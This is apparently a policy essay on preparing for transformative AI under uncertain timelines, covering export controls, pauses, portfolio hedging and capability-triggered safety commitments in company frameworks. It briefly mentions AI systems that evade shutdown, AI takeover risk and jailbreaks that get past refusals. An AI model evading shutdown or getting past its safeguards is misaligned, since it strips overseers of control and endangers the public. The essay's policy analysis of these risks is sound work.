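A bigger problem arises in the loss-of-control scenarios, where as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. The ranking covers each capability separately, and the raters assumed that any later steps a capability relied on were already in place. A government that built only the two top-ranked capabilities might therefore get nothing from them in these scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a partial set may be no better than none. Improvisation would not help much either, because the gap between the capabilities a government would need and those it could improvise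 was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. A scenario about winning the race to AGI had no indispensable capabilities, which may mean that the list is incomplete or that the problem is not one for crisis response.

Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative. They did the rating themselves, and their effectiveness ratings for actions no state has ever taken are informed guesses. A different team would have drawn up different scenarios. The scales are coarse, so they can rank capabilities but can't show how to divide a budget among them. The method assumes a generally competent government without checking any real one, and it leaves open when to invest. Weighting every scenario equally is also an unstated judgement about how much each one matters. A full matrix would need thousands of expert judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but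 says someone must first check them against experts. For now, the pilot is decent evidence that a small team can build such a matrix, but weak evidence about which capabilities to buy.

### Britain's five versions of 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides five more scenarios for testing the candidate measures. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, it accelerates until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it assumes no intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies in each one. Unlike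 the pilot, it does not identify the capabilities a government would need.

The two slow worlds show that the speed of AI progress is only part of what matters. AI reaches the same level in both, but in Slow Burn defences generally keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download, nearly match the best closed ones. Criminals and states attack often, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then evade shutdown. Incident reporting and crisis roles would probably be worthwhile there despite the slow progress. In both worlds, investors cut back and safety research suffers, which strengthens the case for public funding.

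Weight security does less well under the same test. In Open Frontier, a spy has little reason to steal a model because a nearly equal one is free. Theft could matter a great deal in Transformation Economy, where open models trail by about 18 months, and in Take-Off, where the United States controls the best systems and China is close behind.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their own scenarios with these five worlds. They judged that every scenario could happen in at least two of the worlds, sometimes in a weaker form, but that only 14% could happen in Slow Burn. Most fitted a world closer to Take-Off. They conclude that the capabilities are no-regret under the government's own stated uncertainty. This doesn't follow, because a scenario possible in two worlds may be impossible in the other three, and a capability needed only for such scenarios would be wasted there.

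The British scenarios all describe 2030, with short outlooks to 2040, and even the slowest assumes AI substantially more capable than today's. Policymakers can use them to test a measure against different speeds of progress over a few years, but not against a timeline that runs to 2050.

### No-regret or low-regret?

Every measure takes up money, staff or legislative time. Specialists who test frontier models are unavailable for other public work, and a legislature working on incident reporting postpones another bill. At $84 million a year, the US testing body would cost about $2 billion over 25 years. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution may be near, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds of it going well is worth the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost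 any level of precautionary spending. A better argument for the measures is that they also have everyday uses and that their costs are easy to see. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear those costs, with very little effect on innovation.

That reply supports a weaker label. A measure is **low-regret** if it loses little even in its worst scenario, so that b(s) − c ≥ −k for every s, where k is a loss the planner can accept. Fist and colleagues use this term for their list, and one of their criteria is that a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks of automated AI research prove unlikely. Most of the six candidates are low-regret. Crisis roles come closest to no-regret because they cost little and help with many emergencies. Strict weight security is the most doubtful. Somebody still has to choose k, and a finance ministry may choose a smaller value than a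 safety institute would.

The objection that measures may come too late is harder to answer. Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still a bill when Fist and colleagues described it more than a year later. Winter and Bullock rightly treat long lead times as a reason to start now, but even measures started now may not be ready in time.

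Part of the answer is to take the quickest measures first. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which working relationships officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost almost nothing, and a government could probably take them within weeks. The researchers cite work by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, although they needed those networks in place beforehand.

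The word "regret" can also mislead. A no-regret measure only has to beat doing nothing, so a government that adopts one can still do far worse than it would have under the best policy. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2028 and the best policy would have been strict rules in 2026. A government that only trained inspectors would have gained something, but far less than it would have from strict rules. Bullock accepts that people who are confident in strict regulation will find his approach insufficient, but thinks they should prefer it to the status quo. That holds only if preparation does not become an excuse for delaying the rules.

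Some of the measures could also strengthen the companies they are meant to check. Sarma and colleagues note that compliance costs favour rich incumbents over start-ups. One of the models RAND outlines for frontier AI security is an industry-led consortium that certifies compliant firms, and established members might use it to keep newcomers out. Developers can use tests as training targets. Safety research can also make models easier to sell. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety work and helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

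Careful design reduces this danger. Winter and Bullock want security standards to be voluntary, and the Institute for Progress rejects measures that systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Bullock admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, but he still expects companies to benefit, because a surge of public anger could otherwise lead to clumsier regulation.

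Designing measures to work on any timeline cannot settle whether faster AI development is good. The Institute for Progress's 23 measures include securing enough electricity for AI and ensuring that companies can build data centres in America. These two are low-regret for someone who wants the United States to extend its lead, but someone who expects transformative AI within three years and wants more time to prepare may think they do harm.

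## Which measures help on one timeline and do harm on another?

No-regret and low-regret measures lose little no matter when transformative AI arrives. Other proposals do well on one timeline and badly on another, and they can do badly in three ways that people often lump together.

Some measures only become less useful on a different timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of outreach to high school and college students, which does much less good if AI automates its own research by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Other measures are wasted. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, so one begun in 2026 would probably be too late for transformative AI in 2028. The writer would lose time, but nobody else would be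 worse off. A few measures leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried them. Only this last case is a value reversal, in which a measure helps if AI comes soon and does harm if it comes late, or the other way round.

A measure's net value in scenario s is b(s) − c, where b(s) is its benefit and c is its cost. If the measure is wasted, b(s) is near zero, so the loss is about c, and a government can limit it by spending less. In a value reversal, b(s) is negative on one of the timelines, so the measure would do harm there even if it were free.

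### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and extended the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the value of these restrictions depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more. If it arrives soon, Chinese companies will be short of chips when it matters most. If it arrives late, China will have had time to build its own chip industry, and American firms will have given up revenue from sales to China for nothing.

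Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the stronger claim that depriving China of American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively. Ord points out that by 2035 Chinese firms would have had 13 years of practice. He says the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but had shorter timelines in mind.

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls came in. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) define eight possible worlds by whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government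 can enforce them. If China is racing but has a viable alternative to American chips, they consider chip controls essentially useless.

To show a value reversal, and not just that the controls were useless, a critic has to show that they sped up Chinese chip-making enough to leave China stronger than it would have been with free access. There is some evidence for this. Huawei has sold phones with processors made in China, and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built a strong coding model entirely on domestic chips. But the same article also reports that after the United States agreed in December 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, China attached conditions to imports that would protect its push for self-reliance. Beijing apparently wants its own chip industry whether or not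 it can buy American chips, so the controls may have added only a little to the effort.

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum covers the years between the two extremes. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip policy comes too late to matter if timelines are short, and that if they are long, countries will gain more from using AI well than from making chips. A commenter who works on export policy replied that export controls matter most between 2025 and 2035, though he agreed that China could probably catch up a good deal after that. He argued that a ten-to-one American lead in computing power would mean ten times as many AI agents, even if Chinese models were equally good. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, cited a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chip-making equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan,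 South Korea and Japan together. The post's author expected Chinese subsidies to close that gap over a decade, but added in a note that export controls, unlike policies on where to build factories, probably would matter.

Controls on chips also work faster than controls on the machines that make them. A company that cannot buy chips will probably have weaker models within a year or two. A ban on the machines first reduces the number of chips a country can make and only later weakens its models. Such a ban therefore helps little if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and probably helps most if it arrives in the early 2030s.

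Brookings favoured looser export controls in February 2026 partly because it thought AI progress had levelled off. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which counts against that premise, but the argument still applies for anyone who expects superintelligence to be decades away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that smuggling is reportedly widespread, which reduces the controls' benefit on a short timeline but may not reduce the stimulus they give Chinese industry.

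It is therefore plausible but unproven that the controls help on one timeline and do harm on another, since nobody can observe how Chinese chip-making would have developed without them. Whether the result counts as harm also depends on wanting the United States to stay ahead. But the International Center for Law & Economics warns that if China stops depending on Taiwanese chips while America still needs them, Chinese leaders may expect a war over Taiwan to hurt them less, a danger that would worry almost anyone.

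### An early pause

A pause on training more capable models would give safety researchers time to catch up. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a pause in 2027 gives them that time when they need it. If it would arrive in 2045, the same pause mostly holds back models that pose little danger, and it may do lasting harm. Factories would keep making chips, so companies could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended, and abilities might jump instead of rising gradually. Rivals outside the pause could catch up. Politicians who had defended a pause with no visible benefit might find it hard to win support for another.

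Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when delaying superintelligence is worthwhile, counting only the interests of people alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by curing diseases and ageing. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

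In Bostrom's next model, safety work makes a launch safer over time, but some people die while they wait. With a constant death rate and a life expectancy of 40 more years, about 2.5% of people die each year. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about two percentage points. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. An earlier launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

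This model has no timeline, since the launch is available from the start, but it helps explain why an early pause could help on one timeline and do harm on another. Delay is worthwhile only while it is making AI safer, and researchers can probably learn more from a nearly dangerous system than from much earlier ones. For many of the model's settings, Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

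Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the dispute is about whose interests count, as Bostrom's paper sets aside people not yet born. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. For someone who accepts that, a pause can be good on every timeline, provided it makes extinction less likely.

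People also disagree about whether a pause uses up political will or builds it, and there is little evidence for either view. A worldwide pause in 2023 would have kept researchers from studying the stronger models that followed, perhaps with little gain in safety. Supporters of early action can reply that a first pause makes later ones easier, even if it achieves little by itself.

The design of the pause may matter more than the date. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* describes a pause that would reduce risk further than company policies, though with major drawbacks. It would be durable, global, effectively enforced and applied to hardware as well as models. Limits on hardware would prevent a stockpile of chips, and worldwide coverage would stop rivals from catching up. Proposals for rivals to slow down together aim for that coverage. A pause is most likely to do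 harm on a long timeline if it rests on an executive order, which the next president could cancel while chips pile up.

### Detailed rules, fast spending and support for the leader

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from models much like today's, so detailed rules for testing those models would fit it fairly well. By 2035 the rules might no longer fit. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer design they rely on existed. Obsolete rules mostly waste effort, because companies keep filling in forms that no longer provide much useful information. They do harm if officials wrongly believe they cover a new kind of system, or if a legislature considers the matter settled and does nothing more.

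The chip controls show how quickly detailed rules can become outdated. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the government first defined restricted chips by their computing performance and the speed of the connections between them, and later relied mainly on performance. Meanwhile, companies made different versions of their chips for the Chinese market. Somebody needs the power to amend detailed rules, much as the European Commission used guidelines to repair the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. If somebody has that power, outdated rules are probably wasteful rather than harmful.

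Spending philanthropic money quickly is another doubtful case. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by about 2.4 to 7.5 over nine years. A fund that spends everything before 2028 would give up that growth, but on a long timeline its projects would still do some good and some of the researchers it trained would still be working. Fast spending would therefore have high regret on that timeline without doing harm. It also has limits on a short timeline, because it is hard to find projects that can usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars when there is little time to train people.

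Support for the current leading company, through investment or favourable government treatment, looks best on a short timeline, when that company has a good chance of building transformative AI. Forethought adds that people who work on AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies, so their ideas are more likely to be adopted there. On a longer timeline, another company may overtake the leader, or a crash may destroy much of its value, and the support would be wasted. The support could also do harm if it had helped the leader keep out more careful competitors.

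But support could also do harm on a short timeline. Forethought thinks that, apart from a takeover by the AI itself, the main thing that lowers the value of a future with early AI is the risk that a handful of people seize nearly all power. Helping the leader extend its lead would increase that risk. Whether support helps or harms therefore depends less on when AI arrives than on whether one is more afraid of a rival catching up or of the leader having no rivals.

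### Can anyone say which timeline matters more?

Deciding whether to adopt a measure that helps on one timeline and does harm on another requires knowing how much is at stake on each timeline as well as how likely each one is. Forethought compares three scenarios, defined by when AI research becomes fully automated. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, progress is rapid, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, though China has a substantial chance, and the world has had about a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

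Forethought then separates work against AI takeover from all other work, such as preventing coups or improving public debate. The value of work against takeover is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. The value of other work is the improvement in that future multiplied by the probability that no takeover happens. This corrects the common mistake of focusing on the timeline where people can reduce risk most, without asking how good the future they are saving would be.

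The authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying a series of probabilities. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has gone well, and the product is the estimated chance of a nearly ideal future.

| Estimate (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not seize nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
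| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect and bargain well enough to act on those values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

By Mia's figures, the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 timeline, and by Will's it is worth 54% more. Forethought rounds this range to 30 to 50%. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition, but that funders probably don't and should aim closer to 2035. It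 tentatively favours longer timelines for work other than preventing takeover.

These numbers are guesses. Mia and Will differ by a factor of about four on how good the future would be in 2035, although they agree on the order of 2027 and 2035. Mia's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, so the 2045 scenario looks slightly worse than it should. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. Before the calculation, its researchers expected longer timelines to come out best. They hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China is to dominate on a long timeline, which by their estimates makes extreme concentration of power more likely.

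The table compares worlds in which automation arrives at different times without a deliberate delay. It therefore doesn't show that using a pause to delay automation from 2027 to 2035 would improve the future, or that using one to delay it from 2035 to 2045 would make the future worse, which would be a value reversal. Forethought expects slower progress after a late arrival partly because a late arrival would mean that improvements are hard to make, and a pause would not make them any harder. The table also leaves out the probability of takeover, which is the main reason for wanting a pause.

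*Timelines to what?* starts with researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then weights each share by how much difference one person's work could make, multiplying by 3 before 2029, by 1 from 2029 to 2036 and by 1/3 afterwards. Rescaled to total 100%, the weighted shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period after 2036 goes from having the largest share to the smallest.

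The post applies this to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. The degree is the better choice only if the multipliers are left out. As a rough calculation, suppose work in each period counts in proportion to that period's share, and call the early multiplier m. Working throughout scores 15m + 45, while the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. The degree therefore loses once m is above 1.2, so the conclusion doesn't need a multiplier as large as 3. But the multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they may be totally wrong.

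Other arguments are harder to quantify. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them counts for more, and it is easier to predict which companies and governments will matter. People who prepare for an early arrival can also switch to longer projects later, but years spent preparing for a late one cannot be recovered. Other considerations favor preparing for a late arrival, since young people will have more influence in 15 years and some agreements and institutions need many steps that cannot happen at once.

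Two people with the same timelines can reach opposite conclusions about which scenario to work on. One may think catastrophe is unlikely and expect most of the danger to come from advanced AI arriving unusually early, and so work on short timelines. The other may think catastrophe is very likely unless the world has decades to prepare, and so work on long timelines, where success is at least possible.

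### From a robust measure to a robust portfolio

Ord thinks few individual measures need to work on every timeline. His distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from now. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

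Ord recommends judging the whole portfolio of work, with different people and funds covering different timelines. An employee of a leading AI company might concentrate on the next two years and a student on the 2040s, even if they agree on how likely each timeline is. Ord believes that the world does too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may be doing too little to prepare for it arriving late.

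A portfolio can be robust even if each of its measures does harm on some timeline. Suppose measure A is worth +10 on a short timeline and −4 on a long one, and measure B is worth −2 on the short timeline and +10 on the long one. If a planner puts a share w of the budget into A and the rest into B, and the effects add up, the portfolio is worth 12w − 2 on the short timeline and 10 − 14w on the long one. Both are positive for any w between about 17% and 71%, so the planner can do net good on either timeline without a precise forecast. If each measure were instead worth +10 on one timeline and −10 on the other, no mix would do net good on both. For two measures like these, a suitable mix exists only if the product of the two gains is larger than the product of the two harms.

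The effects of real measures often can't simply be added together. If one group persuades a government to tighten chip controls and another later persuades it to loosen them, the country may get neither a secure lead nor a settled market. Chatham House thinks something like this has happened. It calls the differences between the Biden and Trump administrations' policies "the worst of both worlds", because suppliers can't plan even a few years ahead.

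Some measures are also hard to divide. A fund can spend 40% of its money on short timelines, but a legislature cannot usefully impose part of a pause, because a half-enforced one could let chips accumulate and rivals catch up while gaining little time for safety. Hedging therefore suits grants and careers better than laws, which apply the same rule to people who expect different timelines.

Even with grants, someone has to decide how to divide the money. In the example, a planner who cares only about the worst case would put about 46% into A, and one who thinks the short timeline much more likely would put in more. As with the earlier table of losses, any split implies something about the odds, so Ord's portfolio requires a forecast, though not a specific date. Ord says he would start from the probabilities and then lean somewhat further towards short timelines than they warrant, because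 the world is least prepared for an early arrival.

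## How does a commitment tied to a capability work?

An if-then commitment applies only once a model has a stated capability. This avoids the harm that a strict rule or an early pause can do on a long timeline by holding back models that pose little danger. Until a model comes close to that capability, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

### One commitment, part by part

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on early versions of this idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. His main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction.

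The commitment starts from a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. For example, someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons fairly cheaply, but few people have that training, and very few of them want to use it this way. A widely available model that advised as well as a human expert would give expert help to anyone who wanted such a weapon.

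Karnofsky turns this worry into a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The ideal evaluation would give one group of amateurs the model and another only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or record volunteers' conversations with a human expert and check whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert did. Most often they ask the model about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is probably far from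 the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide an amateur through the whole job. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring the safeguards once a model comes near the tripwire.

He defines the safeguards by their results and lets the developer choose the methods. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The developer could train the model to refuse, monitor requests or try to remove the dangerous knowledge, and a "red team" would attack these defences to test them. A developer that cannot meet both standards should not deploy or store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model approaching the tripwire.

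The least settled part of the example is who decides. In 2024 companies judged their own models, though some involved their boards and planned outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought regulators would eventually have to enforce the commitments.

### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire?

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky lists six candidate tripwire capabilities. A model might guide a non-expert through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, or help a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging ones. It might greatly strengthen such a state's cyber operations, or dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. It might make professional persuasion far more effective per dollar. It might also automate or dramatically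 accelerate AI research.

Each candidate capability had to fit a plausible account of very large harm. The rough standard was a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud is a doubtful candidate because banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases. The safeguards also had to be hard to put in place, since developers can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems plausible.

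Karnofsky also wanted descriptions precise enough to guide "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would walk an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could then show this, so he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

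Karnofsky's remaining criterion was that the capability might emerge relatively soon. This keeps the list short, but choosing tripwires then requires a rough view of timelines, even though the commitments contain no dates. If a capability left off the list arrives earlier than he expected, it will have no tripwire. He offers the list as a sketch to provoke discussion, without an in-depth analysis of any one risk.

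### Why no date seems necessary

The argument for tying a commitment to a capability instead of a date is that danger comes from what a system can do, whenever it arrives. People can observe a capability before it causes harm and say in advance what safeguards it calls for. So a company or government can commit to those safeguards now without predicting when such a system will arrive.

How dangerous a model is depends mostly on its capabilities, but also on the defences against it. Karnofsky accepts that tight controls on materials and DNA synthesis might make biological weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A model that is dangerous in 2028 might be much less dangerous in 2045 if laboratories and governments have improved their defences. Whether a law should refer to a model's capabilities, its size or a date depends partly on how well each indicates the danger.

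A commitment tied to a capability assumes that the capability can be observed before it causes harm. This requires tests that work and somebody to run them before the model is released, stolen or used inside the company. The assumption therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can reliably tell that a model has crossed a threshold.

Specifying safeguards in advance is harder than the example suggests. Karnofsky's standard, that a determined user should reliably fail, could be written today, but in 2024 nobody knew how to build a model that met it. Users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past their refusals, and he saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any given time. The practical evidence on whether a standard written in advance holds comes from what companies did when their models reached thresholds.

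Even if all three premises are true, a company that wants to keep its promise without stopping needs a forecast. Karnofsky recommends that companies estimate how many years remain before their models reach a tripwire and staff their security teams accordingly. The commitment itself doesn't need a date because the company has promised to stop. If a company expects the capability in 2032 and it arrives in 2028, the company is delayed, but the public is no worse off. That holds only if the company notices in time and does stop, so much depends on how much warning a trigger gives and whether rivals would stop too.

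Commitments tied to a capability appeal to people with very different timelines. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect serious safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in 2050, or never, can expect little more than some testing. They can sign the same promise for opposite reasons, which they could not do with a pause that started on a fixed date.

### What the companies' frameworks contain now

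The current frameworks are looser than Karnofsky's example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

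Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* was much closer to an if-then rule, allowing Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Today the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

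Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, since April, "tracked" levels for lesser ones. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if AI progress makes the safety buffer too thin. This approach requires an estimate of how far models will improve over the next few months, but not a forecast for 2035.

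If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders. This requirement does not apply to internal use or further development. The company may consider whether others offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, makes the decision.

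OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI moved persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidates, out of the framework, while Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation that it calls exploratory. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August, it applied the framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

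Critics of the *Preparedness Framework* have focused on the "then" part of its commitments. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The objection is fair and applies beyond OpenAI. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail about future evaluations or safeguards, and Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level. Both companies have therefore partly given up the premise that safeguards can be specified in advance. Anthropic instead requires a strong argument that the model is safe, but does not settle who judges that argument.

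### How far the thresholds diverge

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wordings. It uses earlier versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts, so the table below uses their current ones. "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives compared with not having it.

| Capability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
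| Novel weapons | Replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-resourced team | No separate level | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering or synthesis work without people |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does much the same against many hardened critical systems, or devises and runs novel attacks from a general goal |

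The companies agree most about novices and known weapons, but even there they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

For cyberattacks, the differences affect what companies must do. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's condition but not Google DeepMind's. They compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed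 it in 6 of 10, but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its framework did not require any.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which any model that can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. Companies could still set stricter rules. To keep one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that condition.

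One way to compare capability thresholds with harm thresholds is to estimate how much harm a model would add in a year. This means multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtracting the harm that would happen without AI and adjusting for who has access to the model. One such estimate puts the added harm at about $68 billion a year for a model at Mythos Preview's level that is open to the public through an ordinary online service. Safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion.

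Those figures rest largely on the researchers' assumptions, and about 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders can use AI too. The better-supported point is that a model's danger depends on both what it can do and who can use it, and a threshold defined by capability alone leaves out the second. On biology, the researchers found too little evidence to set a number.

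Anthropic and Google DeepMind both define their thresholds for AI research partly by the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind has one level for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and a higher one for the full automation of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost. Anterola and colleagues think a shared test based on the rate of progress would cover all three companies. Such a test requires a baseline forecast of how fast AI would have progressed anyway, though not a forecast of a date.

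### Other triggers, and the case against automatic ones

Capability is only one possible trigger, and Sarma and colleagues advise matching the trigger to the policy area. For security and safety they recommend capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Waiting for deployment would leave out theft and misuse inside the company. For jobs and wages they recommend responding to measured economic effects, since test scores don't measure job losses. They recommend no trigger for research funding and infrastructure, because stopping and starting is costly.

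Incidents can also trigger safety measures. Karnofsky thinks that noticing and reacting may work better than a promise made in advance for risks that build up through many small events. Fraud could be one such risk, because early cases give useful warning and do tolerable harm. But the first incident involving a weapon of mass destruction could itself be the catastrophe.

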